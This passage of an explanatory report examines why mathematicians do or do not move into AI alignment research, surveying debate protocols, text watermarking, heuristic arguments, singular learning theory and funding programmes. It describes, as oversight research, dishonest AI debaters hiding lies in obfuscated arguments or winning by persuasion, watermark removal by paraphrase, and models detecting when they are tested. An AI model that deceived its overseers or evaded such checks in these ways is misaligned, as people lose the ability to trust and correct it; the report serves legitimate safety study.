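Doğan's criticism is more damaging because Doğan accepts the signatories' values and asks why their own institutions do not follow them. Nguyen's comparison is weaker because nobody needed navigators to keep understanding longitude for its own sake, whereas the signatories think understanding is the purpose of their subject.

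For a recruiter, the declaration is mostly evidence that many eminent mathematicians now regard the companies as opponents. Its title uses the word "misalignment", and the signatories connect their complaint with "broader alignment issues" affecting the whole of society, but they mean that the people who control AI want the wrong things from it. They do not discuss how to make an AI system pursue its designers' aims, or ask mathematicians to work on that, so the title is little evidence that leading mathematicians are becoming interested in alignment research.

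### Why others have stayed away

The simplest explanation for staying away is that most mathematicians don't believe AI could kill everyone. Some think the companies exaggerate how powerful their systems are. Joshua Grochow, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Colorado, told Coda Story that the companies' sales pitch is that they have "solved math" and can therefore solve everything, although he accepts that the models now produce real new mathematics. People who distrust that pitch are likely to distrust the same companies' warnings about superintelligence.

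But belief in the risk only partly explains who moves into alignment. Aaronson was not terrified and Barak doubted AI takeover scenarios, yet both moved. Three respondents to the MIT survey wrote that the danger to humanity mattered far more than anything AI might do to mathematics, and one of them called worries about mathematics alone "parochial". All three were still graduate students or postdocs in mathematics or a neighbouring field at the time.

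They may lack a definite problem to work on. Tsimerman's training shows how much this matters, even to a very strong mathematician. When he arrived at Princeton in 2006, his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a long list of books and papers. After eight months of reading, Tsimerman felt overwhelmed. "I need a problem to work on because I can't keep reading theory," he recalls telling Sarnak. Sarnak gave him one in his least favourite subject, and it became his first paper. Somebody who reads about alignment for eight months may well feel the same way, but few people in the field are in a position to give them a suitable problem.

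Taste is another obstacle. Yudkowsky's advisers doubted that money could overcome it, and Tsimerman's experience so far suggests that fear does not make the problems more enjoyable either. Ultracold reports that he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt compelled to do it because the risks were so great. A sense of duty can lead researchers to change fields, but they may find it harder to persist for years if they don't enjoy the work.

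Distrust of AI companies has grown quickly. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all and should use their intellectual authority to oppose its development. He told Coda Story that the AI boom poses major environmental and financial risks to society. Michael Harris, a mathematician in Paris, sees growing resistance to any use of AI in mathematics, especially among young people. Ila Varma, a colleague of Tsimerman's at Toronto, helped to organise a boycott of the July congress. More than 2,600 people supported the boycott. The organisers' main reasons were the war in Iran, American politics and the risks to visiting academics, but Varma takes the response as a sign that mathematicians could also resist AI companies' money.

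Someone who only distrusts the companies could still do alignment research at a university or at a nonprofit such as Timaeus, but a person who agrees with Weinreich might refuse even that, arguing that making AI safer also makes it easier to sell.

The last reason for staying away is loyalty. The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession, and a professor with several doctoral students can't leave suddenly without letting them down. Tsimerman had reduced this obligation by taking no new students. Tao, whom alignment recruiters most wanted, also thinks that AI has plunged mathematics into crisis, but he has taken up the future of mathematics as his cause instead of alignment. Ultracold reports him saying that mathematicians should organise, get political and fight for the heart of their profession.

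### Pushed out or drawn in

Before 2026, the theorists' motives resembled those of the physicists who stayed in biology. Murfet found a question that suited what he already knew, much as Benzer and Gilbert did. Aaronson, like Crick, was attracted by a large question that nobody knew how to answer.

Tsimerman fears AI but has joined a company that makes it. In this he is closer to Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb project and then tried to restrain the bomb's use, than to Wilkins, who reacted to the bomb by turning away from the physics that had produced it. Tsimerman uses the nuclear comparison himself. When Ultracold objected to "doomy" language about AI, he asked whether the same objection would be made to somebody warning about nuclear weapons. He favours international agreements on testing new models, similar to some past arms treaties.

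The pressure on mathematicians in 2026 has no good parallel among the physicists. Physicists had plenty of work after 1945, so one who tried biology and disliked it could go back, as Morrison and Sigurgeirsson did after the phage course. The closest case is Delbrück's in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was crowded and abler people seemed likely to get to the good results first. Many mathematicians now feel this way about AI. Self-doubt made it easier for Delbrück to leave physics, but he chose biology because he already wanted to answer Bohr's question about life.

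The same distinction probably applies to mathematicians. Losing faith in an academic career gives them a reason to leave, but no reason to choose alignment over a start-up, a bank or teaching. Those pushed out by AI will tend to compare salaries, security and how pleasant the work is, and companies doing capabilities research can offer a great deal. Mathematicians will accept worse terms if a question about alignment draws them in, as Murfet did.

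There is little direct evidence on how well people do after such a push. The retractions that Hill and colleagues studied are weak evidence that a forced change does more harm than a chosen one, but they may have hurt scientists in other ways too. People can also have both motives, as Tsimerman does. His paper with Critch appeared ten months before the unit distance result, so his concern about AI did not start as an excuse for leaving a shrinking profession. The collapse he expects in mathematics then meant he had less to give up by acting on that concern.

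A push could help alignment if it leads people to try a field they would otherwise never have looked at, since some of them will find a question they like. But those who don't may stay anyway, because they believe they have nothing to go back to. Morrison and Sigurgeirsson's quick return to physics was good for them and for biology, because it freed places in phage laboratories for people who wanted them.

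Tsimerman's forecast also implies that mathematicians who follow him may not be useful for long. If AI can soon prove theorems better than any human, it will be able to prove theorems about alignment too, and a recruit whose main strength is finding proofs would have perhaps two years to contribute. Someone who is good at deciding what to prove, and at noticing when a precise definition fails to capture what people care about, might be useful for longer. Tsimerman doubts that even these skills will stay out of AI's reach. When Understanding AI's reporter suggested that machines might not learn to build theories, he replied that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research.

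## Which alignment problems can a theorist start on?

Sarnak could hand Tsimerman a problem because number theory has plenty of them, but theorists in alignment have had to make up many of their own. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson admitted that after several years he had no systematic way to apply theoretical computer science to alignment, only a collection of separate problems where it had helped or plausibly could. Debate, watermarking, heuristic arguments and singular learning theory now each give a newcomer something definite to calculate.

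### Debate before a weaker judge

People can train an AI model by judging its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. To get past this limit, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

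Theoretical computer scientists had studied a similar situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. By 1990 theorists had proved that a verifier who asks random questions can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about debate and wanted to know whether theorems like this one could help.

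Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast program that answers yes or no, then asked which kinds of questions it could settle with different amounts of help.

| Help for the judge | What decides the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is H(q) yes? | P: quick to solve |
| One AI offers evidence x | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) yes? | NP: quick to check, given the right evidence |
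| Alice offers x, Bob replies with y | Is there an x that makes H(q, x, y) yes for every y? | One level above NP |
| Alice and Bob take many turns | Is there an x such that for every y there is a z, and so on? | PSPACE |

The last row has the same structure as a board game, where you can win from a position if you have a move such that, for every reply, you have another good move. Complexity theorists already knew how to write every problem in PSPACE this way, so the proof that debate can solve them all takes only two sentences.

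Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her two numbers have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For primes up to a billion, thirty rounds are enough.

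Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only", because people are not fast programs and trained AI systems do not play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

### Lies that nobody can find

Bob could always find Alice's mistake because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. With limited power, he can get stuck. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows Alice has lied somewhere. To find out where, he would have to factor the number, and no publicly known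 method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem, but its debaters had to write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep the short, step-by-step form:

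1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. When they reach a claim small enough to check, a person judges it. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount.

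Alice can also score along the way if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. Bob no longer has to find the lie. If Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither of them can find it, he gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't pick a subclaim on which he is badly wrong, so she earns very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob. They also proved that an honest Bob can, on average, stop a dishonest Alice from profiting, using not much more computing power than she has. The extra power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number must stay small.

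The result for an honest Alice assumes that she knows the answer to every subclaim and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 studies support a drug, because 66 of them do. Overturning the majority would take 17 errors. If we choose those 17 at random from the 66, the majority is overturned every time, but each study is wrong only about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof with 50 steps that must all be right also has a ρ of 50. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

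The original main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three theoretical computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

In October 2026 the same three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on the argument. With 66 supporting studies, he is equally likely to pick any of them. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so he has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. If each study's claim splits into 99 more, and each of those into another 99, there are nearly a million claims at the bottom. Bob still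 has about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the lie.

This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. To go further, a theorist would need a realistic assumption about how people's judgements relate to one another. A good first exercise is to choose a rule for combining evidence, such as a two-thirds majority, and calculate its ρ.

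Other recent work covers how much of the judge's time debate needs and how the debaters learn to play. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs to make grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning.

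Experiments are less encouraging. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from tests where the judge could not see reference material that the debaters had, and a dishonest debater can win by being more convincing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using such protocols in production. However, Li and colleagues mention a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

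### A hidden signal in text

Aaronson worked out his watermark within months of starting at OpenAI. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, p, and picks one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and changed where the randomness came from. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token, and these numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model picks the token with the highest r^(1/p).

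Suppose the next word can be "big" or "large":

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6^(4/3) ≈ 0.51 |
| large | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41 |

The model writes "big", although "large" has the higher r. If r for "large" had been 0.9, "large" would have scored 0.66 and the model would have written it instead.

This rule still picks "large" exactly a quarter of the time. It picks "large" when the r of "large" raised to the power 4 is greater than the r of "big" raised to the power 4/3. This is equivalent to the r of "big" being less than the cube of the r of "large". If the r of "large" is t, this happens with probability t³, and the average of t³ for t between 0 and 1 is 1/4. Readers without the key therefore see the same mix of words as before.

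Anyone with the key can recalculate r for each token in a text, without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities. In ordinary text r averages 0.5. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, averaging about 0.63 in this example. Across a hundred such choices, ordinary text would rarely average more than 0.59, so the difference is easy to detect. Aaronson's test uses logarithms but works on the same principle. The signal disappears when the model has no real choice, as with the token after "2+2=".

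Students can implement the watermark as an exercise. UC San Diego set it as homework, using DNA sequences instead of English, and about half the groups got it right.

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the watermark at OpenAI, but the company decided not to use it, mainly because customers might dislike it and switch to a competitor. Aaronson's *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* reports that Google put a very similar watermark, SynthID, into its Gemini models but restricted who could use the detector, and that in August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark based on SynthID and credited him. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and that OpenAI's own marking efforts mainly cover images and audio. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*,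 only selected users can use the detector for now, but wider access is planned.

You can remove the watermark by having another program translate or paraphrase the text. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir have since designed a watermark that nobody without the key can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Barak and others have shown that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. Aaronson is now interested in marking the ideas in a text instead of its words, and early versions seem to work, but without any guarantee.

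Some alignment researchers told Aaronson that they want to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, and care less about students cheating on essays. He replied that watermarking raises the general question of whether we can always tell when an AI produced something. Being able to tell would be useful if a dangerous AI were sending messages or writing code, but it would not change what the AI was trying to do.

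### Explaining coincidences

Nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network, and testing it on a million random inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on something between proof and testing. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC's founder Paul Christiano and colleagues call for an exact theory of heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate without certainty.

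Number theorists often use such arguments. About 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime, so if we treat n and n + 2 as independent, both should be prime about once in 190 tries. They aren't quite independent, because if n is odd, so is n + 2. Adjusting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about once in 145. Eric Neyman notes in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that Tao used the same kind of reasoning in 2012 to support the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

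Christiano and colleagues wanted a "heuristic estimator", a general procedure for estimating a quantity from a list of arguments about it. They listed properties it should have and left finding such an estimator as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continued the search and linked it to mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

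ARC's no-coincidence conjecture makes this principle precise. In Aaronson's version, a network takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. Suppose every input produces at least one positive output. With n = 10, there are about a million inputs. If the weights were random and the outputs behaved like independent coin flips, all ten outputs would be negative for about one input in a thousand, or about a thousand inputs in total. The chance of there being no such input would be around e^(−1,000), so if a network has none, there is probably a reason.

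The conjecture is that we can always write such a reason down briefly. There should be a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every network with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random networks. Aaronson suspects instead that when a network has an unlikely property, the reason will usually be inscrutable. Either answer would be useful, because inputs with all-negative outputs stand for catastrophic behaviour, and the question is whether we can ever get a short, checkable explanation of why a network has none.

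ARC first stated the conjecture for random reversible circuits, which are simpler than neural networks but may differ from them in important ways. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate in Texas, worked out when the conjecture makes sense for neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a function, and with some choices of function a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that very wide random networks behave like random functions exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The paper leaves open whether the conjecture is true.

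ARC has since moved closer to practice. It estimates the average output of circuits and networks from their structure and tries to do at least as well as random sampling. This gives theorists a benchmark, which the original search for an estimator lacked.

### The geometry of learning

Murfet came to alignment through singular learning theory, Watanabe's work on singularities. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the data. Many parameter settings fit equally well but behave differently on new inputs, so alignment researchers want to know which one training will find. In *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) describes a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program learned only to move right.

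Levine explains the theory with models so small that a newcomer can work them out by hand. Take two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², it is zero at a single point. If the loss is a²b², it is zero along two lines, and the point where they cross is a singularity. We can calculate how much of the square has a loss below a given limit:

| Limit on the loss | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
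|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |

When the limit falls by a factor of 100, so does the first area, but the second falls only by a factor of about 6. For a limit ε, the area shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 in the first model and 1/2 in the second. Textbook statistics assumes that λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

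Watanabe proved that λ controls both which solution a Bayesian learner favours and how well it predicts. Such a learner considers every setting of its parameters and weights each by how well it fits the data. After n examples, the weight of a region of good solutions is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), and the expected error on new data is about λ/n. If two regions fit equally well but their values of λ differ by 1/2, then after a million examples the region with the lower λ will have about a thousand times the weight of the other.

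Companies train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The theory's biggest gap is that nobody has proved that gradient descent tends toward the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. The theory also can't guarantee that the solution with the smallest λ is the one the designers wanted, since "move right" may be simpler than "find the coin".

Researchers can at least measure λ near a trained network by adding noise to gradient descent and seeing how much the loss rises. As a small network trains, this local learning coefficient sometimes jumps when new internal structure forms. Researchers have used related measurements to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) uses such tools to link a network's structure to its training data, so that researchers might choose data to produce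 the structure they want.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) compares the theory with the more common method of identifying a network's parts by interfering with them, which people have to do by hand, one task at a time. Measurements of λ can run automatically over every part of a network, but they can't alone show which computation has changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a favourable outside assessment, describing the programme as using different tools to seek the same basic theory of learning as other groups.

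### An earlier attempt

In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to break it into pieces that would attract mathematicians. Some of the pieces led to good theorems. One is about a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

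Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and they cooperate.

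MIRI researchers and their collaborators also invented logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no quickly computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

MIRI later largely gave up hope of finishing its programme in time, and some people who know the work consider many of the remaining problems ill-defined or intractable. For example, an agent choosing between actions has to work out what would happen if it chose differently. If the agent is a fixed program, the statement that it chooses differently is mathematically false, and anything follows logically from a false statement. Making progress would require deciding what counts as a good answer, which is partly philosophy. Other problems, such as how a program could prove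 things about other programs, including its own successors, are well defined. But no general method can settle such questions for every program, so theorists have to look for special cases with more structure.

### Levine's invitation

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published his invitation in September 2026. He arranged it by mathematical field so that a logician or a geometer can go straight to a familiar subject. It includes eight open problems, most with a small first case. One uses a one-dimensional version of the coin game, in which the coin appears at random places in a fraction ε of the training examples. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network still just moves right. The answer is unknown even when ε is zero and the network has only two neurons in its hidden layer.

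Another problem concerns networks that learn in stages, with long periods of little change between sudden drops in loss. Levine asks whether a suitable version of the learning coefficient rises each time the loss falls. The usual definition doesn't work in the periods between drops, so part of the problem is finding one that does. He suggests running the existing estimator on a simulated network as a first check.

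The collection behind the paper is much larger. One night in July, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. Levine had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Those that passed became the first entries in a public collection, which Levine described when it went online as more than a hundred pages in eight research agendas.

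During these checks, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof about a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs below a certain length. Critch corrected the proof, and a version of the theorem now has a computer-checked proof. One of Levine's eight problems is to determine how long the proofs must be before two such programs cooperate.

### How the problems compare with those in biology

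We can test the four lines of work against the features that helped physicists get started in biology.

| Feature | Debate | Watermarking | Heuristic arguments | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | From proofs; slower from human judges | Yes: a test needs only text and a key | From proofs, and now from comparisons with sampling | Yes, on small networks |
| A quantity to measure | Number of queries; stability, ρ | How often the detector is wrong | Accuracy for a given amount of computing | Local learning coefficient |
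| A use for existing skill | Interactive proofs and query complexity | Probability and cryptography | Complexity theory and probability | Algebraic geometry and statistics |
| A link to a central question | Can weaker judges get the truth from stronger AI? | Weak: where did this text come from? | Can we explain why a network never fails? | Which solution does training find? |
| A partner in the field | Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind, Irving at Resolution | Kirchner at OpenAI | ARC | Timaeus |

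Watermarking has the best feedback, but it is furthest from what an AI system is trying to do. Debate looks like the best choice for a complexity theorist. Chen, Li and Xun corrected a central theorem and then improved on it within about sixteen months of the first version. They relied largely on fractional block sensitivity, a query complexity concept that turned out to be equivalent to stability. Singular learning theory suits geometers for similar reasons, and they can test their ideas on a small network the same day.

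The no-coincidence conjecture is riskier because it could stay open for years, and any counterexample may be an artificial network unlike those a company would train. Dunbar's work with Aaronson shows that a beginner can still contribute by finding a smaller question that has to be answered first.

Levine's problems clearly use skills mathematicians already have, but a mathematician who solves one may still need to find someone in the field who can explain whether the answer matters, especially if an AI system suggested the problem. MIRI's problems used logicians' skills and were closely tied to a central question, but they gave researchers little to measure.

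### Does a formal problem stay relevant?

Theorems such as the one about interactive proofs apply only to exact mathematical statements. Aaronson asks how anyone would turn "this AI will be nice" into such a statement, and adds, "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" If he is right, theorists may be working on a small, easier part of the problem.

Debate theorists have a partial answer, which is to leave niceness undefined. Their theorems let the human judge answer each small question in any way, and guarantee only that the debate reaches the conclusion those answers support. But if the judge's answers are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can also do harm without lying, by revealing information in the transcript that they should have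 kept private.

*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on Manifund, makes the related point that theoretical safety research currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. Past work on these problems supports this. The error in prover-estimator debate was in a definition, and Aaronson and Dunbar had to work out which networks the no-coincidence conjecture could sensibly cover.

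Aaronson's watermark is the best evidence on the other side. His formal requirement, that the model's probabilities must not change, was also what users needed, and products used by millions of people now contain versions of his method. Theory can also give experimenters ideas to test. Barnes's obfuscated arguments came up in experiments, and theorists turned them into an exact problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then ended their paper with suggestions for the next experiments, such as letting one debater express uncertainty instead of having to find the mistake.

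Theory is also one of the few ways to study systems that do not exist yet. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said that any science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, because otherwise researchers can't find out that they have gone wrong.

A formal problem is most likely to stay relevant if somebody can check its assumptions against real systems, which Rashevsky rarely did with his model cells. For debate, the assumption to check is stability. It should hold when many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion and fail when every step has to be right. Real arguments about computer code or scientific results probably mix the two, and measuring how stable they are would be a good joint project for a theorist and an experimenter.

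## What support can a senior theorist get for alignment work today?

A professor who wants to work on a problem like the stability of real arguments needs time, and usually money for students and postdocs. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies pay for alignment research, but Britain's largest alignment fund is closed to new applicants, and a second British programme has moved from theory towards cybersecurity.

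### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025. Several other governments, charities and AI companies contribute to it. According to the fund's website, its first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and grantees could also get computing credits and regular advice from an alignment researcher.

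AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose 60 projects, about one in thirteen, and had £27 million to spend, an average of about £450,000 per project. One grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full-time for two years on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

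Some of the grantees are senior theorists applying the tools of their own field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists with named chairs, study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They are asking, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget, which no one can choose when designing rules for people. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with her colleague Surya Ganguli on a new way to train networks. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it's hard to predict where the ball will stop. Their method conserves energy, as if there were no friction, so the solutions it visits follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether this lets designers steer training towards the solution they want. Another Stanford professor, Ben Van Roy, is building a mathematical model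 of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

There seem to be no published figures on how many grantees were new to alignment or held permanent posts. At least eight are professors at Yale, MIT, Stanford or Northwestern, but universities are more likely to publicise their professors' grants than those of junior staff. At least one of the professors, Ganguli, was not new to alignment. He was on an earlier list of alignment grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving.

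Some of the terms suit a professor. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract for the full length of the grant, which excluded most doctoral students. The grant could pay for postdocs, students and the professor's own time, but not for training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Career changers could apply, but were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Projects usually lasted 6 to 24 months, and the agreement ended if the lead moved to another university.

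In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### ARIA's mathematics programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious, risky research. David Dalrymple set out the original case for its programme in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He argued that proof has an advantage over testing, but few AI researchers were pursuing it. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods.

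ARIA put £59 million into the main programme, *Safeguarded AI*. Theorists were to develop mathematical languages for describing the world, stating what an AI system must not do in it, and checking proofs that the system's outputs comply. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit to build specialised AI that could use these tools, but dropped this plan in late 2025. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so fast that better tools for them would be more useful.

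ARIA's call for theorists has closed, although teams already working on the tools kept their contracts. ARIA now wants teams that can use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team. The funding could suit a professor of software verification, but offers little to a complexity theorist or a geometer.

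Smaller grants, called opportunity seeds, are more open to senior theorists. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) offered £10,000 to £500,000 for up to two years. Applicants submitted a three-page proposal and needed no particular seniority, but ARIA preferred project leads to spend at least half their time on the work, and ideally 80%. Most of the work normally had to be done in Britain. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists fifteen seeds and now invites applications on a rolling basis. Some grant holders, including Murfet and the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, were already in the field. Others are academics whose existing subject is useful for safety, such as Sam Staton at Oxford, who studies programs that compute with probabilities.

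### Philanthropists and fellowships

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Its earlier grants for alignment work on deep learning totaled $15.7 million, and many went to university researchers. A professor can also use philanthropic money to build an alignment group at their own university, as Aaronson did in Texas.

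Some safety funding does not suit theorists. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, supports mostly practical work. The projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or help cause large-scale harm. AISI's Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, including misuse and cyberattacks.

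Most fellowships, including MATS, are for people near the start of their careers. Anthropic's fellows spend four months doing experimental safety research supervised by its staff. Professors already know how to choose a problem and write a paper, and can rarely leave for four months during term. They would probably do better to arrange a sabbatical visit with a group whose problems interest them.

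### Bringing in a whole discipline

Another approach is to invite many people from one discipline at once. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, posted on a forum for users of the Lean proof checker to advertise a three-day conference in London in October 2025. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) said a central aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning and software verification working on safety, including people who had never done so. AISI offered some help with travel.

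Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organised a longer programme at the University of Sydney, which began the following week and ran for six weeks, from 3 November to 12 December. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* explains that many mathematicians want to contribute "but lack a clear entry point into the subject". The organisers therefore wanted to work out guiding questions with AI experts.

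The programme lists about thirty sessions. Kosoy gave seven talks, several of them on how a learner should handle a world more complicated than any hypothesis it can consider. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about how researchers study the inside of a trained network. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, explained how such proofs could help people verify the output of language models. Ronan Hitchcock discussed the noisy method researchers use to measure the learning coefficient of large networks. The method seems to work, but nobody fully understands why, so it is a good problem for a mathematician. Two question sessions covered the state of technical AI safety research, with an AISI researcher, and AI policy.

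Theoretical computer scientists had a shorter event, a workshop at STOC, one of their main annual conferences. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* ran in Salt Lake City from 22 to 24 June 2026. Its organisers argued that generative AI had developed largely without help from theorists, and they wanted to present cases where cryptography, learning theory, statistics and voting theory had already produced practical tools. The topics included tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, detecting AI-generated content, and aligning AI with people who want different things.

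A workshop at STOC reaches theorists who wouldn't travel to an alignment conference, but its three days are only long enough to interest them. The six-week Sydney event gave people time to start working together. Neither event's website reports whether anyone changed field or what papers resulted. The Sydney speakers are weak evidence of recruitment because many of them, including Kosoy, Olah and Murfet, already worked on AI safety.

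### What a professor of fifty would need

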